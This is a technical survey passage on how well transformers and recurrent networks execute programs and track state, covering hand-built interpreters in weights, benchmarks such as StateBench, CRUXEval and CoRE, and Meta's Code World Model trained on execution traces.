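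The difficulty for an ordinary transformer is moving numbers between the text and the network. A network of fixed width can't have a separate slot for every bit, so the proof represents a number v by four numbers, (v, 1, −v, −1), scaled so that the vector has length one. Two such vectors have an inner product of exactly 1 only if they represent the same number. But the model must also convert binary digits into this form and back, and nobody has shown how an ordinary transformer could do that. Comparing numbers this way also requires very precise arithmetic. For 1,000 and 1,001, the inner product is only about 5 × 10⁻¹³ less than 1, which standard 32-bit arithmetic can't distinguish from 1.

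### Interpreters built into the weights

Several groups have directly specified the weights of transformers that execute programs, rather than only proving that such weights exist. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou et al., 2023) presented an early design that runs the same layers repeatedly, with the program and its memory in the input. Its basic version had a single instruction, sufficient for any computation, which subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result is zero or less.

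In March 2026 the company Percepta presented a transformer that interprets WebAssembly, a low-level format into which compilers can translate C programs. The transformer has only seven layers, represents each token with 36 numbers, and writes out a trace of the program as it runs. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) reports that the model executes C code reliably for millions of steps in seconds.

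Percepta's lookup relies on a simple piece of geometry, which @austegard.com, in *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, describes in an account of testing the company's claims. The design places memory addresses on a parabola. Suppose address a has the key (2a, −a²), and the model looks for address q with the query (q, 1). The attention score is then

2aq − a² = q² − (a − q)²,

which is highest when a = q. For q = 5, addresses 4, 5 and 6 score 24, 25 and 24. Because the keys lie on a convex curve, a search can find the highest score without checking every earlier entry. The time for each lookup therefore grows with the logarithm of the trace's length, where standard attention would scan the whole trace.

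*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) overwrites memory instead of logging it. It has 22 instructions and eight layers, and each pass through the layers executes one instruction. Its state is a fixed-size table that holds the program, the memory and the program counter. Attention fetches the instruction whose position matches the program counter, then the values that instruction needs. All 22 instructions share one subtraction circuit, which Turkcan checked on all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers. Loom runs a Sudoku solver and a playable game of Snake.

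Loom's last layer corrects errors. Every stored bit should be exactly −1 or +1, but rounding and small leaks in attention push the values slightly off. The layer resets any value within 0.1 of −1 or +1 to exactly that number, so small errors don't build up over the thousands of passes that a program may need. Written tokens can do something similar for a language model, since a written "11" is exactly 11 however uncertain the activations behind it were, but they don't help if the model writes the wrong number.

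Other developers have put processors inside working language models. *LM²* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) describes Qwenputer, which adds a 32-bit processor to the Qwen3.5-4B model as extra layers. An extension of Qwenputer, called QwenPU, can run a tiny story-writing model as a C program, but needs about 25,000 tokens for each character of the story.

Exact arithmetic is also difficult in these models because their number format represents every whole number exactly only between -256 and 256. Chawla and Dhiman's own system avoids much of this difficulty by training a small story model to use only sums that stay within the limits, then compiling that model directly into the layers. It needs one token per character, but predicts text worse than the story model that QwenPU runs (1.145 bits per character against 0.894, where lower is better).

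People constructed the weights that execute instructions in Percepta's interpreter, Loom and the Qwen processors, rather than having a model learn them by predicting text. When LM²'s compiled circuit writes a story, Qwen's original layers contribute nothing to the output. These systems show that a transformer can execute programs exactly over long runs, but they are not evidence that Qwen or any other language model has learned to do so.

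### Keeping a state instead of rebuilding it

A recurrent network updates a stored state after every token, so it makes more updates in a single pass when the text is longer. Older recurrent networks were slow to train because they had to process tokens in order. Newer ones use only linear updates, which can be combined in pairs as shuffles can, and this makes training much faster.

DeltaNet is one such design. Its state H is a table of numbers, which each token changes by the rule

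H ← (I − βkkᵀ)H + βkvᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and the network computes the direction k, the content v and the strength β from the token. The range of β determines whether the rule can swap two values. Suppose H holds the values 6 and 11, and take k = (1, −1)/√2 and v = 0. With β = 2, the rule exchanges them and gives 11 and 6. With β = 1, it replaces both by 8.5, and no later step can recover which was which. Early versions kept β between 0 and 1. Allowing values up to 2 gives the update negative eigenvalues, which make exact swaps possible.

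*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) compared these designs on shuffles written as Python sessions. Each session rearranges five variables and occasionally prints one of them. The networks were trained on next-token prediction, so they learned about the state only from the printed values. The training sessions had up to 64 commands, with a print after every one, two, four or eight.

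Only DeltaNet with β up to 2 learned to track the variables reliably. It succeeded from all five random starting points and on sessions longer than those in training. The transformer and the DeltaNet with β up to 1 failed, although all three had 280 million parameters. When the researchers limited β in one attention head of the successful network, accuracy dropped sharply, while limiting it in any other head in the same layer had no effect. In that one head, β was close to 2 for most tokens, as the swapping rule requires.

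Siems and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained transformer, Qwen3-0.6B, on similar sessions. It could learn to track simple swaps if the sessions printed the state often enough, but its accuracy fell as the prints became rarer. It did not learn to track shuffles of all five variables.

Linear recurrent networks have a weakness when the text doesn't show some of the updates. If a program swaps two variables only when a random number is below 0.5, a predictor can at best store a probability for each order. When later printed output rules out some orders, the predictor must rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one. A linear update can't do this division, and Siems and colleagues construct sequences on which the stored numbers shrink exponentially. Nonlinear recurrent networks can avoid this problem.

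### What training finds

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* provides the clearest comparison between theory and training, using a set of tests called StateBench. The researchers trained networks with 275 million parameters on series of 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on series of up to 64,000. The recurrent network was Gated DeltaNet, which adds a mechanism for forgetting.

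| Hardest update | Can an idealised transformer do it at any length? | Trained transformers | Trained Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set once | yes | failed on much longer series | right at all lengths |
| Overwrite with a new value | yes | failed on much longer series | right at all lengths |
| Update from own value | yes | failed on much longer series | right at all lengths |
| Swap two variables | no, if TC0 ≠ NC1 | not fully learned even at training lengths | learned, but failed on much longer series |

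The transformers failed at the first three levels, even though suitable weights exist in theory. The length at which they failed depended on how they encoded token positions. One version worked up to about ten times its training length, while another failed on any series longer than those in training. Gated DeltaNet with β up to 2 can in theory track swaps at any length, but the trained network worked only up to about ten times the training length.

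Models trained on ordinary text did worse than those trained directly on the task. Two 7-billion-parameter Olmo models reached only about 90% accuracy when variables could change value, and did no better than guessing on swaps. Small models that were nearly perfect on the easiest task in one format performed close to chance when the same updates were written as spreadsheet edits. A model that had learned a general rule for assignment should not depend so heavily on the format.

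Larger models do much better but have the same trouble with long series. When asked for the final state, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna all did well at the two easier levels. At the two harder levels, their accuracy fell to chance once the inputs reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. One of those levels needs only repeated addition within a fixed range, so the limit on transformers can't explain the failure there. A reasoning model could write out every addition, but even very rare errors would add up over thousands of updates.

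## How accurately do current models predict what a program will do?

The programs in StateBench only update variables, thousands of times in a row. Most programs are less uniform, and a model can sometimes work out what they return without following every update. Researchers usually test this ability with output prediction, in which they give a model a program and an input, prevent it from running the code, and compare its answer with the result of a real run.

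### From toy programs to contest programs

In *Learning to Execute* (2014), Zaremba and Sutskever trained recurrent networks to predict the results of small synthetic programs. In 2021, Nye and colleagues found that transformers did better if they first wrote the intermediate steps on a "scratchpad". In 2024, Gu and colleagues released CRUXEval, which became the standard test. It has 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, and a model has to predict the output from an input or find an input that produces a given output. Its developers kept only functions that an undergraduate-level programmer could work out mentally, according to *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). For example, a function might double the string "hi", put "b" in front and "a" behind, and return "bhihia".

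High scores on functions that run for only a few steps are no longer very informative, because a method that works on them may still break down over a thousand steps. Whether the model can use tools also matters. *Codoku* (2026) reports that GLM 5.2, working as a coding agent, solved all 1,600 CRUXEval tasks in under five minutes each, but an agent can run each function instead of predicting what it will do.

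### Four questions about each program

In October 2026, Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, extended the CRUXEval task to longer runs and to intermediate states. Their benchmark has 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. Each case has four questions:

- What does the program print for an input that leads to a short run?
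- What does it print for an input that leads to a longer run?
- On the longer run, what values do certain variables have partway through a loop?
- What values do the same variables have just after the loop ends?

For the last two questions, the model is given a copy of the program with a few added lines that print the variables and stop the program. An answer counts as correct only if every value is right.

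Most of the cases (318) use solutions to the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Another 22 come from a second contest collection, 30 are textbook algorithms, and 30 run a single library routine on different inputs.

One contest program takes a string of zeros and ones. For every stretch of the string, it combines the digits from left to right with the NAND operation, which gives 0 only if both its inputs are 1. It then counts the stretches that come to 1. Shortened and with the variables renamed, the program is:

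```python
zeros = ones = total = 0
for digit in text:
    if digit == "0":
        zeros, ones = 1, zeros + ones
    else:
        zeros, ones = ones, zeros + 1
    total += ones
print(total)
```

Here `zeros` and `ones` count the stretches ending at the current digit that come to 0 and to 1. The short input is 00110:

| Digit read | zeros | ones | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
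| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The program prints 9. The long input is 01 repeated 501 times, so the loop runs 1,002 times, and the program prints 251,502.

A model can find the total without writing out all 1,002 rows. After one, two, three and four repetitions of 01, the total is 2, 6, 12 and 20, which is n(n + 1) for n repetitions. A model that spots this pattern after eight rows needs only one multiplication, 501 × 502 = 251,502.

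The question about the state inside the loop is harder to answer this way. The model must give the values before pass 502, when the loop has finished 250 repetitions and read one more 0. The total is then 250 × 251 + 500 = 63,250. A model that counts one pass too many gets 63,252.

Chen and colleagues tested four models without tools, and asked each question once. They tested three of the models both with and without written-out reasoning, though for GPT-5.6 Sol "off" means the minimal setting. The table gives the percentage of right answers:

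| Model | Reasoning | Output, short run | Output, long run | State inside loop | State after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | minimal | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | high | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
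| Qwen3.8-27B | off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

(The percentages leave out 49 requests that returned nothing, 47 of them from GPT-5.6 Sol at the minimal setting. Counting these as wrong lowers no figure by more than a point.)

With reasoning on, the weakest and strongest models are 11 points apart on short runs and 49 points apart on the state after the loop. A test that used only short runs would make Qwen3.8-27B look nearly as good as GPT-5.6 Sol.

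The two output questions use the same code, so Chen and colleagues could compare them directly. Of 2,397 pairs of answers about Python programs, 528 were right on the shorter input and wrong on the longer one, while 147 were the reverse. Accuracy was therefore 15.9 percentage points lower on the longer input. With high reasoning, the drop was 22.8 points. The longer inputs may also lead to larger numbers, different branches and longer answers, so the length of the run may not explain the whole drop.

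The library routine was by far the hardest program. It comes from NetworkX, a Python library for working with graphs, and uses the network simplex method to find the cheapest way to send goods through a network. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning correctly answered 6 of 120 questions about it, and none of the 60 about its state. The other six settings answered none correctly. Answers had to match exactly, but ignoring spaces and line breaks at either end would have made only five more answers correct.

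It is unclear why this routine is so hard. It scores 88 on a standard measure of branching, but Chen and colleagues found no consistent link between branching and errors anywhere in the benchmark. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol did equally well (about 82%) on the textbook algorithms, which have a median branching score of 7.5, and on the 22 programs from the second contest collection, which have a median of 39.5. One routine is also too little to show how models do on library code in general.

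### How much reasoning helps

Reasoning makes more difference than the choice of model. Over all four questions, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 25.2% to 74.8%, DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 8.6% to 63.8%, and Qwen3.8-27B's from 6.3% to 39.4%. Without reasoning, DeepSeek and Qwen almost never gave a correct state. We would expect this if a single pass through a fixed number of layers can't follow a long program run. But the "high" and "off" reasoning settings mean different things for different models, and the comparison didn't control for how much text each model wrote.

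The amount of reasoning also affects accuracy. In *PetriBench*, Koussios, Jäger and colleagues (2026) tested models on Petri nets, another kind of closed discrete system. A Petri net has places that hold tokens and transitions that, when they fire, remove tokens from some places and add them to others. A transition can fire only if its input places hold enough tokens. The questions include how many different states the net can reach within a given number of firings and whether it can get stuck.

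| Model | Medium effort | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.3% | 59.8% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58.1% | 71.8% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38.5% | 41.3% | not reported |

These scores are for the hardest questions, where guessing would get about 25%. GPT-5.6 Sol barely beat guessing at medium effort, but at extra-high effort it scored highest of all the models tested. Claude Opus 5 gained nothing from the last increase in effort. Chen and colleagues didn't test GPT-5.6 Sol at extra-high effort, so it may do better than 77.0% on long runs.

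Few of the newest models have reported scores for predicting what a program will do. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 appear only in StateBench, which uses sequences of assignments that are much simpler than contest programs. No benchmark in this section tested Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4.

### Do small errors add up?

If errors are independent and permanent, as the earlier estimates assumed, a language model that gets each step right with probability p gets n steps right with probability pⁿ. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) uses this formula to explain why debugging without a trace is difficult: with p = 0.98, the chance of getting 50 steps right is about 36%. With p = 0.999, the chance for 1,000 steps is about 37%. A model that simulated all 1,002 passes of the NAND program could make only about one error per 3,800 passes to be right 77%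 of the time.

The grid experiments by Xu and colleagues allow a direct test. GPT-5.6 Sol got 183 of 192 grids right after one event, so p is about 0.953:

| Events | Predicted by pⁿ | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 8 | 68% | 76% |
| 16 | 46% | 45% |
| 32 | 22% | 30% |
| 64 | 5% | 13% |

The pⁿ prediction is roughly right but too low for the longest histories, partly because some kinds of event are much easier than others. After 64 events, 24 of the 25 correct grids came from two of the eight kinds, one that recolours a connected region and one that packs each line of cells towards an edge. Averaging over easy and hard tasks makes accuracy fall more slowly than pⁿ. Suppose p, the accuracy for one step, is 0.99 for half the tasks and 0.90 for the other half. The average p is 0.945, which predicts about 3% accuracy after 64 steps, but the true average is 26%, nearly all of it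 from the easy half.

The model does much worse for programs. Chen and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how the length of a run affects the odds of an error (the ratio of wrong answers to right ones). They analysed 8,721 answers about 313 Python programs, excluding the NetworkX routine, and adjusted for the model setting, the type of question, the source of the program and the largest amount of data the program held at once. They estimated that each doubling of the run's length multiplied the odds of an error by 1.05, with a 95% interval from 0.99 to 1.11, which is consistent with no effect.

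The compounding model predicts a far larger effect. If a language model is right with probability s on one run, it should be right with probability s² on a run twice as long. The odds of an error then rise from (1 − s)/s to (1 − s²)/s², a factor of 1 + 1/s, which is never less than 2. For a language model that is right 77% of the time, doubling the run should reduce accuracy to 59%. Multiplying the odds of an error by 1.05 would reduce it only to 76%.

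A second version of the analysis gives about the same result for what happens when a run simply gets longer. It also includes the amount of data the program held, summed over every moment of the run, and the factor for length rises to 1.20 (interval 1.03 to 1.42). But doubling the length of a run normally doubles this total as well, and the factor for the total is 0.86, so together they give about 1.04.

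Longer inputs lower accuracy by 15.9 points, yet the regression finds little effect of run length. This is because it adjusts for the type of question, and "short run" and "long run" are two of the types, so the drop from one to the other counts as an effect of question type. The remaining effect of length comes from comparing different programs within the same type. Among long-run questions, for example, programs with longer runs cause hardly any more errors.

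One likely reason is that models don't simulate every step. Using the NAND program's formula takes the same effort for 500 repetitions as for 5,000. A model can also recognise that a program sorts a list and write down the sorted list without following the comparisons. This would also help explain why questions about the state inside a loop are harder, since you can't work out what the list looks like after 37 passes just from knowing that the program sorts it.

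Other explanations don't involve shortcuts. If a model misreads a condition, it may be wrong whether the loop makes ten passes or ten thousand. The longest-running programs may also repeat the simplest steps. Chen and colleagues point out that accuracy alone can't show which method a model used.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* provides some evidence that the number of steps the answer depends on affects accuracy more than the length of the program does. It uses four versions of each sequence, with the same number of variables and the assignments in the same places. The models that did well when the answer depended only on the last assignment to each variable fell to chance when it depended on every assignment.

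Grid-Bench is closer to the second case. Its events are arbitrary, so there is rarely a formula for the result, and the model has to give the whole grid. The NetworkX routine may be similar, though six correct answers are too few to tell.

A model given a correct rule for what a program does can still apply the rule incorrectly. In a small pilot, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a checked rule for each of 12 difficult programs, such as a recurrence that the loop follows. The model gave 26 right answers out of 36 with the rule and 24 without it. When it also had to explain its answers, it got 24 right both with and without the rule. In some explanations, it stated the rule correctly but then made an arithmetic mistake or miscopied the input.

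### Right outputs with wrong intermediate values

If models often use shortcuts, they should sometimes give the right output but the wrong intermediate values, and this happened in the October benchmark. On long runs, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning gave the right output in 308 of 400 cases but the right state after the loop in only 254, so it got the output right and the state wrong in at least 54 cases. It answered the two questions in separate sessions, so some of these errors may be slips that it wouldn't repeat.

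Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CoRE*, published in April, studied this more directly. They collected 255 working solutions to 60 programming problems, about four for each problem, and tested eight models in two ways. The output test is strict: a model passes only if it predicts the right output for every version of the same program. The other test asks about moments during a run. For example, a loop replaces each number in the list [1, 5, 9] after the first with the last digit of twice that number plus the one before it. What does the 5 become? (The answer is 1, the last digit of 11.)

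| Model | Outputs, plain prompt | Intermediate values, plain prompt | Outputs, step by step | Intermediate values, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.6% | 19.0% | 87.9% | 64.9% |
| o3 | 83.5% | 9.7% | 82.4% | 67.6% |
| Claude 4.5 | 65.9% | 62.4% | 68.1% | 64.2% |
| Claude 3.7 | 12.1% | 61.9% | 56.0% | 63.0% |

Gao and colleagues call the pattern in GPT-5's first two scores "superficial execution". They think the model finds the right output using rules of thumb and makes up the program's intermediate states.

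The other rows suggest that this is not the whole explanation. With the plain prompt, Claude 3.7 scored far lower than GPT-5 on outputs but more than three times as high on intermediate values. GPT-5's score also more than tripled when it was prompted to execute the program step by step. The wording of the prompt may therefore account for much of the gap.

Seven of the eight models scored between 63.0% and 67.6% on the step-by-step questions about intermediate values, although their output scores ranged from 34% to 88%. When such different models all miss about a third of the questions, some of those questions may be unclear or have wrong answers. Language models wrote the questions, but five experts checked them.

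The comparison between versions of a program is more convincing. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 was right on 95.4% of individual versions but passed the strict test only 84.6% of the time. Models also tended to do best on code written by models from their own family. A predictor that followed the rules of Python exactly would give the same answer for every version, whoever wrote it.

### Other languages and real repositories

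*SURGE* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2025) is a broader test of language models as world models of code. It has 1,160 problems in eight areas, including several programming languages, scientific computing, programs with bugs, and mathematical proofs that a computer checks. The best model in the main comparison was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now more than two years old. When it reasoned step by step, it scored 96% on Python programs and 91% on C++ programs, but only 65% on Rust programs and 41% on algorithms that take a long time to run. Its average score was 59, which is not a percentage of right answers because some areas give partial credit.

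Programs in everyday use are much larger. *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (Taherkhani, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) evaluated five models on 480 questions about what happens when tests run in 12 real Python repositories. The models could browse the files but not run them. A typical question involves about 600 function calls and nearly 4,000 executed lines. The best model, GPT-5.4, answered 37.7% correctly. On questions about a single test, it scored 69.6% on predicting which lines of a function run, 48.1% on predicting the program state, and 25.6% on predicting paths through several functions.

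GPT-5.4 scored only 6.8% when asked which assignment supplied each value that the program used. These answers can be long lists, and a single wrong entry makes the whole list wrong. A model that got each entry right 98% of the time would get a list of 44 entries completely right only 41% of the time. But strict marking can't explain most of GPT-5.4's failures. Taherkhani and colleagues checked all 299 of its wrong answers and found that 93% were substantially wrong, rather than just badly formatted or off by a few details. For one function, the correct list had 44 entries, but GPT-5.4 listed 260 because it included assignments in other functions that the question didn't cover.

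The choice of programs also affects the scores. *CodeAlchemy* describes TraceEval, a test in which models predict traces of programs in 14 languages. For each language, the test uses the 75 programs on which three models had done worst, after removing those on which all three failed almost completely. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not one of the three, got only 5.6% exactly right. Because these programs are unusually hard, its score can't be compared with scores on ordinary ones.

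## What does training on execution traces change, and which errors remain?

Source code rarely shows the values its variables take during a run, but an interpreter can log them at every step. Meta collected many such logs to train its Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter transformer that it released to researchers in September 2025.

### What a trace contains

Meta's researchers collected Python functions from public sources and generated inputs for them, partly by prompting another language model and partly by fuzzing (trying many semi-random inputs). They traced more than 120 million functions by running them and recording the local variables at each line. They also traced contest solutions and the tests of real software repositories. The model trained on 8 trillion tokens of general text and code, then on 5 trillion more, 30% of which were either execution traces or records of software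 agents at work.

A trace consists of frames. Each frame lists the local variables and then the line that is about to run, with two dots for any value that hasn't changed. Suppose the doubling loop is the body of a function `f` that returns x. Without the markers that separate its parts, the trace of `f(3)` would look like this:

| Frame | Variables before the line runs | Line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x: 3 | `def f(x):` |
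| 2 | x: .. | `for i in range(3):` |
| 3 | x: .., i: 0 | `x = x*2 - i` |
| 4 | x: 6, i: .. | `for i in range(3):` |
| 5 | x: .., i: 1 | `x = x*2 - i` |
| 6 | x: 11, i: .. | `for i in range(3):` |
| 7 | x: .., i: 2 | `x = x*2 - i` |
| 8 | x: 20, i: .. | `for i in range(3):` |
| 9 | x: .., i: .. | `return x` |
| 10 | (returns 20) | `return x` |

The model still trains on next-token prediction, but many of the tokens now depend on what the program does. After frame 5, it has to predict 11, which appears nowhere in the source code, and then the loop header, because that line runs next.

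The frames don't hold the whole program state. They omit global variables and the function's outside effects, such as writing a file. They also show values but not which names share an object, so the frames look the same after `a = [1]; b = a` as after `a = [1]; b = [1]`, and the model has to use the code to tell the two apart.

### Strict traces and free reasoning

*CWM* compares four ways of answering CRUXEval's output questions, before and after reinforcement learning. In this last stage of training, the model attempts problems and earns rewards for correct solutions.

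| How the model answers | Before reinforcement learning | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| States the output directly | 67.8% | 66.6% |
| Jumps straight to the return frame | 59.1% | 58.1% |
| Writes the full trace | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| Reasons freely in ordinary language | 83.3% | 94.3% |

The text of *CWM* gives final scores of 88% for full traces and 94.0% for free reasoning. With the same model and format, writing a full trace scores about 30 points higher than jumping straight to the result, so the difference comes from writing out the steps. Free reasoning is more accurate than a full trace, but it uses 1,164 tokens on average, compared with 497.

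The comparison is somewhat biased against traces, which were more accurate than free reasoning before reinforcement learning. The training then rewarded solutions that the model reached by free reasoning, and that method gained 11 points while the result for traces did not change.

Two examples in *CWM* show what each method is good at. In the first, a function changes a list while looping over its positions:

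```python
def f(nums):
    a = 0
    for i in range(len(nums)):
        nums.insert(i, nums[a])
        a += 1
    return nums
```

For the list [1, 3, -1, 1, -2, 6], every pass inserts another 1 near the front, so the result is seven 1s followed by 3, -1, 1, -2 and 6. The model's trace was correct. When the model reasoned freely, it misread the fourth element as 3 on the fourth pass, although the list it had just written had a 1 there. It repeated the mistake when it checked its work.

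In the other example, the error is in a single line, `i = max(sequence.index(value) - len(sequence) // 3, 0)`, with "hosu" as the sequence and "o" as the value. The letter is at position 1 and 4 // 3 is 1, so i is 0. The model got 0 in free reasoning, where it worked through the parts. A trace allows only one step per line, however much computation the line requires, so there the model had to give the value in one step. It wrote 1, and the final answer was missing the "h".

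### Does simulating code help a model write it?

Meta's researchers started from the premise that a model that knows what programs do should also be better at writing them. They tested this with smaller models of 8 billion parameters. All of them trained on the same 6 trillion tokens, followed by another trillion with different additions:

| Additions | Output prediction | Input prediction | Repository bugs fixed |
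|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 44.1% | 14.6% |
| Proposed code changes from GitHub | 44.6% | 45.8% | 18.6% |
| Code changes and traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 18.4% |
| Code changes, traces and agent records | 74.5% | 54.8% | 22.1% |

The first two columns show CRUXEval scores. The last shows scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software repositories, after some further training. Training on traces raised output prediction by 29 points but had no measurable effect on bug fixing, which improved when the researchers added records of agents working in repositories. Rahmani credits code world models with "substantial gains" on software engineering benchmarks, but this experiment provides no evidence that traces contributed to them.

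The result doesn't refute the premise either. With 500 problems, chance can easily shift a score near 18% by a couple of points, which could hide a small gain. An agent fixing a repository can run the tests, so it has less need to predict what the code will do. Simulation should matter more for a model that writes a program without running it.

The evidence that this training helps models write code is mixed. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models on traces that another model had rewritten as plain-language explanations. Output prediction on CRUXEval rose from 37.5% to 68.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 48.5% to 75.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Scores on standard code-writing tests did not fall, but that does not show that the training helped. The same researchers did get better solutions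 when a model used its predicted runs to choose among its own attempts, so simulation may help mainly when a model uses it explicitly.

*CodeAlchemy* used a broader set of traces, covering 1.3 million files in 14 languages. It started with 4 million files, used a language model to insert 15 to 25 reporting points into each, and discarded about three quarters because their traces were empty or differed between runs. It then compared 3-billion-parameter models trained on a mixture of synthetic data with and without the traces. Adding the traces raised the score for writing such traces, based on overlap with the correct lines, from 0.75 to 12.10 out of 100. Output prediction on CRUXEval rose only from 38.5% to 40.8%.

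The effects on writing short Python functions were mixed. Scores fell from 42.7% to 40.2% on the HumanEval test, a difference of about four problems, and rose from 31.0% to 38.6% on the MBPP test. The MBPP gain is hard to interpret because MBPP scores also depend on whether a model keeps unconventional function names such as `is_Power_Of_Two`.

The contrast with Meta's 29-point gain probably arises because Meta used far more trace data and took most of it from short Python functions with generated inputs, like those in CRUXEval. Even in Meta's experiment, the gain shrank to about 6 points when the model had to find an input that would produce a given output. Training on traces also seems to give no special advantage in judging whether a program ever stops. On 230 Python programs, half of which run forever, the Code World Model and Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size, both scored about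 94% with reasoning.

### Traces that outgrow the budget

Rahmani's *Debugging code world models*, published in February 2026, examines the errors that remain after training on traces. The Code World Model wrote traces for all 800 CRUXEval functions and for 723 test runs from HumanEval. It predicted the output correctly for 85.0% of the CRUXEval functions and 91.4% of the HumanEval runs.

Some of the failures were traces that hit the 8,000-token limit before the program finished. This happened in 0.8% of the CRUXEval cases but in 4.1% of the HumanEval cases, where it was almost as common as a wrong answer (4.5%). A trace grows with the number of lines executed, which can be large even for a short program. The programs that hit the limit typically had nested loops over a string or loops that processed a long input one character at a time.

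According to the figures in *CWM*, the average frame on CRUXEval takes about 23 tokens, so 8,000 tokens hold roughly 350 executed lines. The NAND program from the October benchmark executes four lines on each of its 1,002 passes, so its trace would need more than 90,000 tokens. That would fit in the Code World Model's maximum context of 131,000 tokens, but a trace twice as long would not.

Rahmani attributes these failures to the cost of writing out every state and not to mistakes in execution. At least one case doesn't fit that explanation:

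```python
for n in numbers[index:]:
    numbers.insert(index, n)
```

Rahmani lists this as an infinite loop caused by a growing list. But `numbers[index:]` makes a copy, which doesn't grow when the program inserts into the original, so the real loop ends. If the model's trace went on forever, the model had probably treated the loop as running over the original list, and a larger token budget wouldn't have helped.

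### Why strings go wrong

On CRUXEval, strings made up 46% of the expected outputs but 73% of the failures, not counting traces that ran out of tokens. The error rate was about 22% for strings and 7% for everything else. Strings were also overrepresented among the failures on HumanEval (17% of outputs, 44% of failures), though there were only 32 wrong answers.

To separate the data type from the rest of the program, Rahmani nested simple functions inside one another, so that each worked on the result of the last. The model first had to apply 25 string functions one at a time, with ten examples of each. Rahmani kept the 15 functions on which it was right at least 90% of the time, with an average of 95.3%, and combined them at random, 100 times for each depth of nesting. If each function kept its own error rate, accuracy should have fallen slowly:

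| Nested string functions | Expected from single-function accuracy | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 75% |
| 3 | 87% | 58% |
| 4 | 82% | 39% |
| 5 | 79% | 25% |

With five nested functions on numbers, lists, sets, dictionaries, single characters, true-or-false values or the bits of a number, the model made no mistakes.

Rahmani's explanation is tokenization, the process that cuts text into tokens before a model reads it. The same characters can end up in different tokens depending on their neighbours. Python's `rsplit` cuts a string at a separator, starting from the right. Cutting "a-.-.b" at each "-." should give "a", an empty string and "b". By itself, the separator "-." is one token, number 14863. But the tokenizer cuts the longer string like this:

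| Text | `a` | `-` | `.-` | `.` | `b` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 64 | 12 | 12898 | 13 | 65 |

The separator appears twice in the string, but each occurrence straddles a token boundary, so the model can't find it by looking for the separator's own token, 14863. The model answered "a", "-" and "b". In a chain of string functions, each step can change where the token boundaries fall in the next step's input.

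Tokenization is a plausible cause of the `rsplit` error, but the experiments don't show that it accounts for most string errors. Rahmani did not test whether changing the tokenization removes them. The nesting test also varied difficulty along with data type. The functions on other types were much easier, such as adding a zero to a list, doubling a number or returning a character unchanged. Many of the string functions change every character, and some make the string longer. Putting hyphens between the letters of "qgjucy" turns 6 characters into 11, and the next function has to process all 11. Longer strings would lower accuracy at greater depths even with perfect tokenization. Running the same functions on lists of single characters would help separate the two explanations.

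The output's type is also a poor guide to where an error began. One CRUXEval function removes letters from a list while looping over it, then joins the rest into a string. The wrong answer is counted as a string error, although the difficulty is in the loop.

Other failures look like gaps in the model's knowledge of Python's built-in methods. For example, `rstrip(chars)` removes any of the given characters from the end of a string, in any order. The model returned "XQuery 2.2" when the correct answer was "XQuery 2.", leaving a "2" that it should have removed. A trace shows such a method call as a single step, with only the string before and after, so the model has to infer the rule from examples or know it from documentation.

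Rahmani also used a program to rewrite the failed cases so that hidden steps became explicit. It named intermediate results and replaced some string methods with loops over single characters. Accuracy rose from 85.0% to 90.4% on CRUXEval, but only from 25% to 28% on five nested string functions. The rewriting covered only a few operations, such as finding or counting one character, so the small gain is weak evidence against tokenization as a cause of the errors. The larger gain is biased upward, because Rahmani rewrote only the failures and so missed any correct answers that the rewriting would have spoiled.

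### Losing the place in a long run

Rahmani tested the Code World Model on long runs using the five-object shuffles, written as Python programs. Each program sets five variables and then rearranges their values in 8 to 128 lines such as `a, b, c, d, e = c, e, b, a, d`. The model wrote a trace, and Rahmani checked the final values. Accuracy fell as the programs got longer and collapsed beyond 64 lines. In a blog post about the experiment, Rahmani reports zero accuracy from 64 lines onward.

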